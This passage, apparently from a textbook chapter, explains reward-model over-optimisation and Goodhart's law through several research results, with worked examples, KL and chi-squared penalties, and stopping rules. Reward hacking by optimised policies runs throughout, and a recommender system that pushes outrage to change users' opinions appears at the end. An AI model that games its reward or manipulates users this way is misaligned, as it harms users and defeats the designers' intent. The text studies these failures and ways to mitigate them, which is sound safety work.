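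Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to extremal Goodhart, because optimised answers move outside the range of the comparisons. They link α to regressional Goodhart. They did not expect their models to be capable of adversarial strategies, and they warn that the curves may not hold for models that are.

One sample prompt is the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Out of 10 answers, the one with the highest proxy score was a sponge, with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. Out of 100, it was an answer about a tornado, which raised the proxy score to 0.90 while the gold score fell to −0.34. Out of 30,000, it was an answer about a pothole, with a proxy score of 0.95 and a gold score of 0.55, which is higher than the gold score of the correct answer, a sponge. The experiment measures the gap between the proxy and gold models, and any gap between the gold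 model and what people want would add to it.

### Finding the peak of a curve

Suppose α = 1 and β = 0.2 in the best-of-n formula. These are illustrative values. The slope of d(α − βd) is α − 2βd, which reaches zero at

d = α/2β = 2.5.

The KL at the peak is 2.5² = 6.25 nats, and the gold score there is α²/4β = 1.25. The number of samples n that gives this KL satisfies log n − (n − 1)/n = 6.25. For large n the fraction is almost 1, so log n is about 7.25 and n is about 1,400.

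| Samples (n) | KL in nats | d | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.40 | 1.18 | 0.90 |
| 100 | 3.62 | 1.90 | 1.18 |
| 1,400 | 6.24 | 2.50 | 1.25 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 1.16 |
| 1,000,000 | 12.82 | 3.58 | 1.02 |

The first ten samples provide more than 70% of the greatest possible gain. The gold score returns to zero only at d = 5, which would take about 200 billion samples. Best-of-n applies mild pressure because KL grows only with the logarithm of n. In Gao and colleagues' reinforcement learning runs without a penalty, KL grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps, so a long run can move the model much further from its starting policy.

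KL is a poor way to compare the two methods, though. Reinforcement learning reached the same gold score as best-of-n at a much higher KL, and its score also began to fall at a higher KL. A policy can change in ways unrelated to the reward, and those changes also increase its KL.

### Measurements since 2022

Some newer methods train the policy directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model, but they still over-optimise. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that Gao and colleagues' reinforcement learning formula also fits these methods. With GPT-4's judgements in place of a gold score, the formula had half the error of a quadratic curve.

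Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the synthetic experiment with newer models and a larger gold model. The gold model has 70 billion parameters, and the proxies have between 0.6 and 4 billion. They varied the number of comparisons, C, from 600 to 300,000, and for each proxy they looked for the highest gold score that best-of-n could reach with up to 8,192 samples.

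They also derived a limit on that score. If the gold scores of possible answers follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the gain over the base policy is at most

σ√(2 × min{KL, log(1 + 2pC)}),

where p is the fraction of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The first term in the brackets limits how much the policy can select. The second limits how much anyone can know. C comparisons involve at most 2C different answers, of which about 2pC are relevant, and the best of N normal draws is about √(2 log N) standard deviations above the mean. With 1,000 relevant answers the limit is 3.7σ, and with a million it is 5.3σ, so a thousandfold increase in data raises it by only about 40%.

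The measured peaks followed this pattern. A straight line in √log C accounted for between 95% and 99% of the variation in the peak gold score, across proxy sizes and with or without noise in the labels. For the smallest proxies, though, a line in log C fit about equally well. The result suggests that the KL budget should grow like log(pC). The number of samples should then grow in proportion to the number of comparisons, according to the best-of-n formula.

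The derived limit agrees with the 2022 finding that the gold score at first rises roughly with the square root of KL. But the fits to the experiments cover only how the peak depends on the amount of data, so they do not test that rise. Aouad and colleagues used only best-of-n and a reweighting of sampled answers that imitates reinforcement learning. They did not train a policy or use human raters, and they name both as future work.

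Developers would like a simpler check, such as how often a reward model agrees with held-out comparisons. Gao and colleagues found weak evidence that reward models with equal error on this check withstand optimisation equally well. But Liu and colleagues warn that a reward model's accuracy may not match its performance when it is used for selection or training, and that many reward models generalise poorly to new domains and formats.

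### Why the tail of the error matters

The proxy is M = G + X, where X is the error. The effect of hard selection depends on how often X takes extreme values. X has a *heavy tail* if the probability that X exceeds x shrinks more slowly than any exponential as x grows. Otherwise its tail is light, like that of a normal distribution.

Suppose G is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and an answer has M = 10. If the error X is also standard normal, the most likely combination is G = 5 and X = 5. This is about 70 billion times as likely as G = 0 and X = 10, because two moderately rare events are much more likely together than one extremely rare event. Suppose instead that X exceeds x with probability 1/x³, for x of at least 1. An error of 10 is then 1/16 as likely as an error of 5, while a G of 5 is as rare as before. This makes G = 0 and X = 10 about 17,000 times as likely as the even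 split, so a large search selects an answer of ordinary quality with an enormous error.

*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) analyses several such cases in which X is independent of G. With normal errors, the correlation between M and G among the top scorers falls to zero, but extremely slowly. If G has an upper limit and X follows a power law, the expected value of G first rises as selection gets stronger, then falls back towards its value with no selection.

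On the way down, M and G can be negatively correlated among the top scorers. Suppose G lies between 0 and 1, the density of the error X falls as 1/x^3.5, and the cut-off for M is 10. An answer with G = 1 needs an error of at least 9 to pass, and one with G = 0 needs an error of at least 10. Under this power law, errors above a minimum exceed it by two thirds of that minimum on average, which is 6 for G = 1 and about 6.7 for G = 0. The answers that pass therefore have an average M of 16 if G = 1 and about 16.7 if G = 0.

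El-Mhamdi and Hoang draw a rule of thumb from cases like this. If M and G have a correlation of 0.9, selecting less than about the top half may be harmful. Selecting the top 1% safely would require a correlation of 0.99995. If the errors are normally distributed, much narrower selection is safe, so the correlation alone is not enough to decide how hard to optimise.

Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, let the error depend on the goal and sort the outcomes by what happens as the cut-off for M rises:

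| Case | What happens under extreme selection |
|---|---|
| No Goodhart | M and G stay positively correlated, and the expected goal approaches its maximum |
| Benign | The correlation falls to zero, but the expected goal still approaches its maximum |
| Weak | The expected goal stays below some level short of its maximum |
| Strong | The expected goal falls to its minimum |

El-Mhamdi and Hoang used "strong" to mean a negative correlation. Under the newer definitions, their power-law example is "weak", because the goal returns to its average rather than its minimum.

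When the goal G and the error X are jointly normal and G varies more, the case is benign because raising the proxy cut-off still raises the average goal. If G has variance 2 and X has variance 1, raising an already high cut-off by one point raises the average goal by about 0.67 points when G and X are independent, 0.63 when their covariance is 0.5, and 0.75 when it is −0.5.

The strong case requires the error to be large on answers where the goal is low, so it depends on which answers have large errors as well as on the error's tail. In Majka and El-Mhamdi's example, doubling a high cut-off divides the expected goal by 4 for one error distribution and by 8 for another with a lighter tail. This reverses the usual effect of tail weight.

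### How a KL penalty can fail

A KL penalty is meant to keep the policy close to answers that the reward model scores reliably. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that the penalty can fail completely when the reward model's error has a heavy tail.

The power-law error from the first example exceeds x with probability 1/x³. This calculation leaves out quality. Under the base policy, an error above 1,000 has a probability of one in a billion, and such errors average 1,500. Suppose a new policy gives answers with these errors 1% of the time and otherwise behaves like the base policy. Its expected score rises by about 15, with a KL of only 0.15 nats. If a policy instead gives answers with errors above 100,000, which average 150,000, once in 10,000 times, its expected score also rises by about 15, but its KL is only 0.0024 nats. By going further into the tail,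 a policy can reach any expected score with an arbitrarily small KL. The average value of the goal hardly changes, because almost all the answers are the same as before.

The theorem shows that such policies exist, but training may not find them. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that both the score and the KL would grow large, and the goal might then improve. They also prove that if error and goal are independent, both have light tails and the goal has no upper limit, then the best policy can reach any level of the goal when the penalty is weak enough.

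They looked for heavy tails in the scores of two open reward models, using tens of thousands of random or model-written texts. The scores looked light-tailed, apart from one ambiguous result on random text. They also searched for texts with unusually high scores, but a policy that produced the best of these 1% of the time would gain less than 0.03 points on average, with a KL divergence of more than 13 nats. They could not search every possible text, so they may have missed some extreme scores.

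Light tails and independence together rule out the decline that Gao and colleagues measured, but Kwa and colleagues suspect that independence fails. In an example adapted from theirs, the reward model scores very good and very bad answers exactly but makes large errors on middling ones. Although the errors average zero at every level of quality, extreme scores come almost entirely from middling answers, so the expected goal value levels off as selection for high scores gets stronger. If the largest errors were on bad answers, as they might be for long and repetitive text, the expected goal value would fall.

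### Stopping early and retraining

On the illustrative best-of-n curve, *early stopping* means drawing about 1,400 samples. The exact number hardly matters, since stopping at 100 or 60,000 gives a gold score less than 0.1 points below the peak. Finding the peak is harder without a gold score, because developers can't tell from the proxy score that they have passed it. They need fresh human judgements of the optimised answers.

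In Gao and colleagues' experiments, a KL penalty had the same effect on the gold score as early stopping. The gold score depended on how far the policy had diverged from its starting point, measured by KL, regardless of the penalty, and the penalty made training converge sooner. The penalty also widened the gap between proxy and gold scores. They caution that this result may be sensitive to the training settings.

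Retraining the reward model on comparisons of the policy's new answers looks more promising in theory. If developers divide a distance d into k equal stages and retrain at each one, Gao and colleagues' formula predicts an extra gold score of βd log k. With α = 1 and β = 0.5, a single reinforcement learning run peaks at d = 2.72 with a gold score of 1.36. Dividing the same distance into four stages would raise the score by 1.88 to 3.24. This assumes that α and β stay the same at every stage and that the distances add up, which Gao and colleagues did not test. Retraining would not reduce the regressional shortfall.

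### Combining several reward models

An *ensemble* combines the scores of several reward models, either by averaging them or by a more pessimistic rule such as taking the lowest. If the goal and a single model's error are independent normal variables with equal variance, each extra point of score corresponds on average to half a point of the goal. Averaging four models with independent errors cuts the error variance to a quarter and raises this to 0.8 points. But if half of the error variance is common to all the models, averaging four raises it only to 0.62 points, and adding more models cannot raise it above 0.67.

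Reward models trained on the same comparisons are likely to share errors. If raters favoured long answers, the diagram has an arrow from length to every model in the ensemble, and averaging their scores does not remove that influence. Gao and colleagues give substantial correlation between reward models as one reason their synthetic results might not carry over to human raters. Aouad and colleagues list ensembles among the methods that can reduce over-optimisation, and they cite a paper by Eisenstein and colleagues (2023) whose title includes the phrase "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking".

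### A different penalty for correlated proxies

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, propose replacing the KL divergence. They call a reward an r-correlated proxy if its correlation r with the true reward is positive over the situations and actions that the base policy produces. They define reward hacking as occurring when optimising such a proxy leaves the true reward lower than under the base policy. This definition excludes rewards that were never reasonable proxies and gives a clear threshold for failure.

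Their penalty uses the *chi-squared divergence*, χ², which is the squared ratio of new to old probability, averaged over the old policy's behaviour, minus 1. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) gives the penalty's strength as the proxy's standard deviation times √(1 − r²). That is 0.44 standard deviations for a correlation r of 0.9 and 0.14 for a correlation of 0.99.

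A short calculation shows where this number comes from. Measure both rewards in standard deviations from their means under the base policy. The proxy then equals r times the true reward plus √(1 − r²) times a remainder that is uncorrelated with the true reward. A change of policy can raise the average of that remainder by at most √χ². Therefore

gain in true reward ≥ (gain in proxy − √(1 − r²) × √χ²) / r.

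Suppose r = 0.9 and the proxy is normally distributed. A policy that keeps only the top half of answers has χ² = 1 and raises the proxy by 0.80, so the true reward must rise by at least (0.80 − 0.44)/0.9 = 0.40. A policy that keeps only the top 1% has χ² = 99 and raises the proxy by 2.67, but only a rise of more than 4.34 would guarantee any improvement in the true reward.

The guarantee holds whenever the variances are finite, even if the tails are heavy. The two policies that defeated the KL penalty have KL divergences of 0.15 and 0.0024 nats, but their chi-squared divergences are about 100,000 and 10 million. For these policies, the chi-squared penalty grows as the KL penalty shrinks. But the chi-squared penalty is very cautious when errors are light-tailed. If both rewards were normally distributed, keeping the top 1% would raise the true reward by 2.4. Developers also need some measurements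 of the true reward to estimate r.

For agents that act over many steps, Laidlaw and colleagues apply the penalty to the *occupancy measure*, which is how often a policy reaches each situation and takes each action there. In tests on traffic control, pandemic policy, blood glucose control and RLHF, penalising occupancy gave higher true reward than the usual penalty on action choices. Chi-squared penalties often did better than KL penalties and were less sensitive to the penalty's strength.

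### Removing the arrow from surface features

The remaining approach changes the reward model so that surface features no longer affect the score. Fokoué describes *causal reward models*, which should give the same score to two cases that differ only in irrelevant features. One way to get this is to average the score over the irrelevant feature z:

causal score of answer y = Σ over z of score(y, z) × P(z).

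Suppose answers of the same quality score 1 when short and 2 when long, and half of all answers are long. The causal score is 1.5 for both, so a policy no longer gains by adding length. In the diagram, the arrow from length to score is gone.

Fokoué's condition, as written, varies the prompt and keeps the response fixed, so it would also have to cover features of the response to deal with length. Someone also has to decide which features are irrelevant. A hard question may need a long answer, in which case length affects quality and belongs on an intended path. Fokoué also suggests using randomly assigned response templates to separate the effect of quality from that of format. But a template changes the format itself, so raters may react to it directly, which would spoil the comparison.

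*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* describes related experiments that added a correction for length to the training objective. The correction changed the trade-off between KL and answer quality, but it did not prevent over-optimisation and may have made it worse. One possible reason, based on the diagram, is that the correction leaves the paths through tone, formatting and other surface features open.

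## A reward that leaves out part of what the designer values

A learned reward model can credit answers for something nobody wanted, such as extra length. A reward can also leave out something the designer values. Suppose the school district wants pupils to learn calculation and stay curious, but tests only calculation. Even if the test measures calculation accurately, the tutor gets no reward for an hour spent on curiosity.

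### A world with limited resources

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) describes the state of the world by a list of L features. The designer's utility, U, rises with each feature. The agent's utility is a proxy that rises with some of the features and does not depend on the rest. A state is possible only if the resources it requires stay within a fixed limit, and raising any feature requires more resources. Each feature also has a lower bound. The agent may take any route through the possible states, as long as it brings the proxy as close as it can to its maximum.

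Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the example of a content platform whose designer cares about advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of the community. The designer's utility, U, is the sum of these four features, and their squares may add up to at most 100. The proxy counts only revenue and engagement. As invented starting values, suppose these two are at 1 each and the other two at 7, for a total of 16, and that no feature can fall below zero. As the agent shifts resources towards revenue and engagement, the total can rise to 20, with all four features at 5. If the agent keeps going, revenue and engagement end at about 7.1 each and the other two at zero, for a total of about 14. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell found that the designer eventually lost utility whichever two features the proxy counted.

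Economists had already studied this problem in employment. In Holmström and Milgrom's (1991) multi-task incentive theory, a worker divides effort among several tasks, some of which the employer can measure better than others. Pay that depends on the measured tasks draws effort away from the rest. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) cites this work as a forerunner of the problem of specifying rewards for AI.

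### Why the omitted features fall

Suppose the agent has settled in a state with the highest possible proxy value, but some omitted feature is still above its lower bound. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that this is impossible:

1. Lower the omitted feature slightly. The proxy does not change, because it ignores that feature.
2. The cost falls, because cost rises with every feature.
3. Spend the saving on a feature that the proxy counts.
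4. The proxy is now higher, so the original state did not have the highest possible value.

The same argument applies to every omitted feature, so they all end at their lower bounds.

In a causal influence diagram of the tutor's case, her decision has arrows to calculation and curiosity. Both have arrows to the district's goal, G, but only calculation has an arrow to the tutor's utility node (the diamond). No path runs from curiosity to that node, so the tutor has no instrumental control incentive on curiosity. It falls as a side effect of how she divides her time.

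Step 2 does not always hold in practice, because an omitted feature is partly protected if the counted features depend on it. If a district leaves sleep out of its measure, a tutor could gain hours of practice by keeping pupils up late. But tired pupils calculate badly, so past some point less sleep would lower the score.

### An example with two features

Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization*, reduces the model to two features, x and y, which might be happiness and beauty. True value is x + y, neither feature can fall below zero, and the budget is

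2^x + 2^y ≤ 20.

Each further point of a feature uses twice as much of the budget as the one before. The best state has x and y both at about 3.32, with a value of 6.64. Suppose beauty (y) is hard to measure, so the proxy is x alone. The table shows one possible route from (3, 3), in which the agent uses up the spare budget before it cuts y.

| x | y | Cost | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 16 | 6 |
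| 3.58 | 3 | 20 | 6.58 |
| 4 | 2 | 20 | 6 |
| 4.17 | 1 | 20 | 5.17 |
| 4.25 | 0 | 20 | 4.25 |

Giving up the last point of y adds only 0.08 points of x, but the agent still does it because y doesn't count toward the proxy.

If the agent starts from (2, 2), where true value is 4, it ends in the same corner with a value of 4.25, so the designer is slightly better off than at the start. On the way, the agent may pass through (4, 2), where the value is 6, and then lose much of that gain.

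### When the loss leaves the designer worse off

Driving the omitted features to their minimum is not always disastrous. To show when it is, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell use a condition called *compactness*. It requires that, for every utility level u, the set of states that fit the budget and give the designer at least u, ignoring the lower bounds, is bounded and includes its own edges. Moving far enough in any direction then makes a state either over budget or worth less than u. Neth's example meets the condition. Since x cannot exceed 4.32, a state worth at least 4 needs a y of at least −0.32.

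Compactness holds, roughly, when each feature adds less and less utility per unit of cost as it grows. Under this condition, any proxy that omits a feature can lead to an arbitrarily bad result if the lower bound of an omitted feature is low enough. For example, if y could fall to −10, maximising x would give a true value of about −5.7. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove the converse, that the guarantee fails without compactness.

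Neth objects that compactness is too weak to explain why proxies fail. Compactness holds in his example with a lower bound of zero, yet an agent that starts from (2, 2) leaves the designer better off. The theorem describes what would happen with lower bounds that the real world may not have.

He also objects that compactness is too strong, because it excludes every utility function with a lower bound. Suppose true value is 1/(1 + e^−(x + y)) instead of x + y. This ranks all states in the same order but always lies between 0 and 1. Every feasible state is now worth at least 0, however far y falls below zero, so compactness fails. The agent still ends at (4.25, 0), and the designer still prefers (3, 3).

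Neth proposes two other conditions:

- **Minimal Balance.** In every best possible state, at least one omitted feature is above its lower bound. Maximising the proxy then cannot produce a best state.
- **Actual Balance.** Some omitted feature is above its lower bound at the start, and every possible state with that feature at its lower bound is worse than the start. Maximising the proxy then leaves the designer worse off than doing nothing.

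Minimal Balance holds in the example because the best state has y at 3.32. Actual Balance depends on the starting point. The best state with y at zero has a utility of 4.25, so the condition holds from (3, 3) but not from (2, 2). Switching to the bounded utility function doesn't change these results, because both conditions depend only on how the states are ranked.

Neth also measures the loss from maximising the proxy. The designer gets 4.25, about 2.4 less than the 6.64 of the best possible state, so it would be worth sacrificing up to about 2.4 to find and maximise the true value instead. Compared with the starting point, the designer loses 1.75 from (3, 3) and gains 0.25 from (2, 2).

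Actual Balance is easier to believe than compactness, but it comes close to assuming the conclusion. The earlier theorem shows that the omitted features end at their minimum, and Actual Balance adds that this would be worse than the status quo. A district that cannot measure curiosity would still have to judge whether any gain in calculation could make up for losing all curiosity. Neth thinks such judgements are often reasonable, because the current world is at least somewhat balanced.

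### Rewriting the proxy along the way

One of the two remedies Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider is to require the agent to keep every omitted feature unchanged. Any gain in a suitably chosen proxy is then a gain in true utility, but the agent would have to protect many features that nobody has listed.

In the other remedy, the designer replaces the proxy at regular intervals. The designer works out each feature's *sensitivity*, the extra utility it brings per unit of extra cost, and has the proxy count the most sensitive features. In Neth's example, this means counting whichever of x and y is lower. The designer is sure to gain only if the agent wastes no resources and moves slowly enough for the designer to update the proxy in time. Combining the two remedies leads to the best possible state if the proxy always counts the most and least sensitive features and the agent holds all the others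 fixed.

Neth replies that a designer who could measure the sensitivity of every feature would hardly need a proxy. He prefers a weaker rule, which is to stop when things get worse, look for a better proxy and start again. The designer then needs to know only whether true utility is rising or falling. Even that can be hard to tell, because harm may appear late or have some other cause. An agent that is unsure of its objective might also ask before it sacrifices a feature nobody has mentioned.

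### Proxies that never reverse a preference

In reinforcement learning, an agent acts many times, and a *reward function* assigns a reward to each action in each situation. A policy's *return* is its expected total reward, usually with less weight on later rewards. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call a proxy and a true reward *hackable* on a set of policies if the set contains two policies, π and π′, such that

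proxy return of π < proxy return of π′, but true return of π > true return of π′.

If no such pair exists, the rewards are *unhackable*. An unhackable proxy may score two policies equally when the designer prefers one, but it never scores the less preferred policy higher.

Their example is a robot that chooses which of three rooms to clean. The owner values each room at 1. A proxy that rewards the attic and the bedroom but omits the kitchen is unhackable, because the kitchen is never worth more than a room the proxy rewards. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning only the attic above cleaning the other two rooms, while the owner would prefer the reverse.

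Even the better of these proxies fails if the robot can act at random. A policy that cleans only the attic, and only half the time, has a return of 0.5 under both rewards. A policy that always cleans just the kitchen has a proxy return of 0 and a true return of 1, so the proxy ranks the two policies in the wrong order.

The difficulty is general because a return is a weighted sum of the policy's *visit counts*, which record how often it takes each action in each situation. The rewards are the weights. If the policy's action probabilities can vary slightly in every direction, and the two rewards weight the visit counts differently, some small change will usually raise one return and lower the other. Skalse and colleagues prove that, unless the designer is indifferent between all the policies, an unhackable proxy on any set of policies with this much freedom must either rank them exactly as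 the true reward does or give them all the same return. This still holds when the set includes only policies with a nearly optimal proxy return, or only nearly deterministic policies.

Useful proxies can exist when the set of policies is finite. Skalse and colleagues claimed that they always exist if at least two policies have different visit counts. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects the theorem by requiring that the visit counts do not all lie on one line. The original claim fails for two policies alone, because if the designer prefers one of them, a proxy that isn't indifferent must either agree with the designer or reverse the preference.

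Skalse and colleagues admit that unhackability is a very strict standard. Misranking a single pair of policies violates it, even if training would never find those policies. A robot that learns to wash dishes is unlikely to discover a policy that solves climate change, so it hardly matters that the dishwashing reward would undervalue such a policy. They write that "hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking". They still advise against treating a learned reward as safe to maximise, and suggest using it to train a policy in a controlled setting, then checking the policy before deployment.

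### Why the true return turns down

Whether a hackable proxy does harm depends on the policies that training passes through. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) use geometry to explain why further training on a proxy can start to lower the true return. In an environment with finitely many situations and actions, the visit counts of all possible policies form a solid with flat faces, whose corners correspond to deterministic policies. Each reward function is a direction in this space, and a policy's return is how far its visit counts lie in that direction.

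Training tends to follow the steepest route. From inside the solid, it moves in the proxy's direction until it hits a face, then slides along the face in whichever direction still raises the proxy fastest. If the angle between the proxy and the true reward is less than 90 degrees, the true return rises on the way to the face. But the direction of travel changes at the face, and moving in the new direction can lower the true return.

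In an invented two-dimensional example, the available policies fill a triangle with corners at (0, 0), (5, 0) and (0, 5). The designer's return is x + 2y, and the proxy counts only x.

- Training starts at (1, 1), where the true return is 3.
- It moves straight towards higher x and reaches the sloping side at (4, 1). The true return is now 6.
- It slides down that side to (5, 0). The proxy rises from 4 to 5, and the true return falls to 5.

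Each new face turns the route further from the proxy's original direction, so the risk that the true reward will start to fall grows as training continues. This risk is smaller when the proxy and the true reward point in similar directions.

To see how common such downturns are, Karwowski and colleagues generated small artificial environments, including grids, trees and random networks, with up to 512 situations. For each environment, they drew a true reward and an unrelated reward at random, blended the two to make ten proxies, and optimised each proxy with increasing pressure. Across 30,400 data points, the true return rose and then fell in 19.3% of the experiments. This figure depends on how they drew the rewards, so it doesn't estimate the rate in real systems, but it does show that downturns are common, though not inevitable.

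### Stopping before the turn

Karwowski and colleagues also derive a rule for when to stop. Suppose the designer knows that the angle between proxy and true reward is at most θ. Training should stop as soon as

gain in proxy return per unit of distance < sin θ × length of the proxy's reward vector.

Beyond that point, the true return would fall for at least one reward function within the angle θ.

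In the triangle, the angle between x and x + 2y is about 63 degrees, its sine is 0.89, and the proxy's reward vector has length 1. The proxy return rises by 1 per unit of distance on the way to (4, 1) but by only 0.71 along the side, which is below 0.89, so training stops at (4, 1), just before the true return would fall.

Because the rule guards against the worst case, it can stop training while the true return is still rising. If the true return were 2x + y and the designer still knew only that the angle was at most 63 degrees, training would again stop at (4, 1), with a true return of 9, although continuing to (5, 0) would give 10. In the experiments, early stopping prevented every downturn but lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the type and size of the environment. The loss was smaller when the proxy was close to the true reward.

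Designers also have to estimate θ, which they might do from the amount of training data or from expert judgements of the true reward. If their estimate is too low, the guarantee no longer holds, and the result can be as bad as with no stopping rule.

### How much information a safe proxy needs

Marklund and colleagues study an agent that knows its environment completely and maximises a proxy without restraint. The reward depends only on the outcome, and the designer must choose the proxy before anyone knows which outcomes will be attainable.

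They define a catastrophe by comparing two policies, both chosen without knowledge of what the designer wants. The first is also chosen without knowledge of the environment, and is useless but mostly harmless. For example, a humanoid robot run by an untrained network falls over. The second is chosen with perfect knowledge of the environment to maximise an arbitrary reward. It could rearrange the world to suit that reward, which would probably be far worse. A result is catastrophic if its value falls below some threshold V between the values of these two outcomes.

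Their main theorem gives the least information about the designer's wishes that a proxy must contain to stay above the threshold:

information ≥ (1/p) × KL(V ‖ q).

Here q is the value achieved with the best arbitrary reward, plus half its standard deviation. The KL term compares two coins that land heads with probabilities V and q. An outcome's attainability is the chance, averaged over possible environments, that a capable agent aiming for it could bring it about, and p is the highest attainability of any outcome.

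Suppose V = 0.5, q = 0.01 and p is one in a million. The KL term is then about 2.3 bits, so the proxy needs at least 2.3 million bits. The factor of a million arises because the designer does not know which outcomes will be attainable, so the proxy has to identify about a million good ones before the agent can expect to reach one. A human choice between two answers conveys at most one bit, which means at least 2.3 million comparisons. (Gao and colleagues used 100,000 in their reward-model experiments.)

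Marklund and colleagues expect the real requirement to be far higher. For a coding agent that maintains a company's software, they suggest that specifying one outcome might take terabytes, and that the designer might need to specify millions or billions of outcomes. But the KL term depends on how many bits it takes to pick out some good outcome, which can be far fewer than it takes to write that outcome down. If one outcome in a trillion is good, 40 bits are enough to find one. The requirement would reach terabytes only if good outcomes were almost unimaginably rare.

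The theorem also assumes that knowing the value of one outcome gives no information about the value of any other, so a designer's objection to a blackout on Monday would not imply an objection to one on Tuesday. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge this and prove a second version, in which outcomes are grouped and all outcomes in a group have equal value. The limit has the same form, but p is now the chance of reaching any outcome in a group.

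They argue that p would stay tiny if all the outcomes in a group were attainable in exactly the same environments. This is hard to accept for a broad group such as "the power stays on all year", which covers a vast number of possible records. A capable operator could probably bring about one of them in almost any environment. If p is close to 1, the example needs about 2.3 bits instead of 2.3 million.

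Another assumption is that knowing what is attainable gives no clue to what the designer wants. That seems doubtful for a power grid, which people built to supply electricity. Marklund and colleagues write that their results apply to any objective that current industrial methods produce. The theorem applies whether the proxy came from code or from training data, but it still depends on these assumptions about the designer's wishes and the environment. It also does not cover a designer who can correct the proxy as the agent works, an approach that Marklund and colleagues call promising.

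### Why limited capability can help

If the agent is less capable, even a poor proxy can be useful. Marklund and colleagues call this *Goldilocks' law*. Their limited agent starts from a random choice among policies that looked equally good before anyone knew the environment. It then maximises

λ × expected proxy reward − KL divergence from the random choice.

A higher λ means more optimisation pressure. The probability of each policy is proportional to e^(λ × its proxy reward).

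Suppose there are 10,000 policies. In this invented example, the proxy distinguishes good policies from mediocre ones but greatly overrates a single disastrous one:

| Number of policies | True value | Proxy reward |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 0.6 | 1 |
| 4,999 | 0.4 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 10 |

With no pressure, the average true value is 0.50. At λ = 0.5 it rises to 0.52, because the agent favours the good policies and still has only about a 1% chance of choosing the disastrous one. At λ = 1 that chance is more than half, and the average falls to 0.25. At λ = 2 the average is almost zero.

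Under Goldilocks' law, for any amount of information, however small, some proxy containing no more than that amount does better than the random choice when combined with some positive λ, as long as the initial policies sometimes differ in true value. The theorem does not give the size of the improvement or a way to find the right λ. In the example, the best λ raises the average by only about 0.02, and a designer who overshot it would lose far more.

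### Does every imperfect proxy eventually fail?

If failing means falling short of the best possible result, most imperfect proxies probably fail, but some succeed even though they omit something the designer values. Neth gives an example in which the budget is x + y ≤ 5, neither feature can fall below zero, true value is x + 2y and the proxy is y. The agent drives x to zero, as the theorem predicts, and ends at (0, 5). This is also the designer's best state, because each unit of budget adds more true value when spent on y than on x.

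The true reward is less certain to fall from an earlier peak, and it did not do so in most of Karwowski and colleagues' experiments. Pan and colleagues, cited by Skalse and colleagues, built proxies by hand for several more realistic tasks and found reward hacking in 5 of 9 settings.

The designer ends up worse off than at the start only under further conditions. This outcome is close to what Laidlaw and colleagues mean by reward hacking. In Neth's model, it is certain if Actual Balance holds, but that condition can fail when the designer starts from a poor position.

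None of these results establishes how soon an omitted feature would reach its minimum. Neth's conclusions hold only in the long run, and an agent may run out of ability or time before it drives any feature that low. This limit is less reassuring as agents improve. A designer can still ask whether the omitted features compete with the counted ones for resources, and how low they could fall before the proxy fell too. A tutor rewarded only for calculation scores could spend all the time for curiosity on calculation before the district saw any warning in the scores.

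## A recommender system rewarded for clicks

A system that recommends posts may get more clicks by changing users' opinions, which its designers leave out of the reward. It may therefore have a stronger incentive to do harm than a tutor who neglects her pupils' curiosity, because she gains nothing from their boredom except the time she saves.

### Two paths to a click

Everitt and colleagues describe a system that picks a series of posts for a user. Its designers want it to show posts that suit the user's interests, without using polarising content to make the user's clicks more predictable. This goal is the designer's utility, G, while the agent's utility is the number of clicks.

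In the diagram, the square is the choice of posts and the diamond is clicks. One round node represents the user's original opinions, and another represents the opinions the user holds after reading the posts. There is also a node for the system's model of the original opinions, with an information link to the choice of posts. Two paths lead from the decision to the diamond:

- posts → clicks
- posts → influenced opinions → clicks

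The designers intend only the first path, since people click on posts that interest them. Because of the second path, the diagram allows an instrumental control incentive on the influenced opinions, but not on the original opinions, which the system cannot change. Everitt and colleagues suggest that strong emotions might make a user's clicks easier to predict. If so, the system could gain by showing posts that provoke those emotions.

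Suppose the system chooses between two feeds, with these invented numbers of clicks per 100 posts:

| Feed | Clicks if opinions stay as they were | Clicks once the feed has had its effect |
|---|---|---|
| Varied | 30 | 30 |
| Outrage | 20 | 50 |

The system picks the outrage feed and gets 50 clicks. If the user had kept their original opinions, the same feed would have earned only 20, so 30 of the 50 clicks depend on changing the user's opinions. The designers would have chosen the varied feed, which does not change the user's opinions.

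### Rewarding predicted clicks

Everitt and colleagues propose that the designers train a separate model of the user's preferences and reward the system for the clicks this model predicts instead of the clicks the user makes. The diamond now represents predicted clicks, with arrows from the posts and from the model of the user's original opinions.

This removes the arrow from influenced opinions to the diamond, which breaks the unintended path. The arrow from posts to influenced opinions remains, because posts can still change people's minds, but the system is no longer rewarded for this. In the example, the varied feed now earns 30 and the outrage feed 20, so the system picks the varied feed. It still has a control incentive on predicted clicks, which gives it a reason to find posts the user will like.

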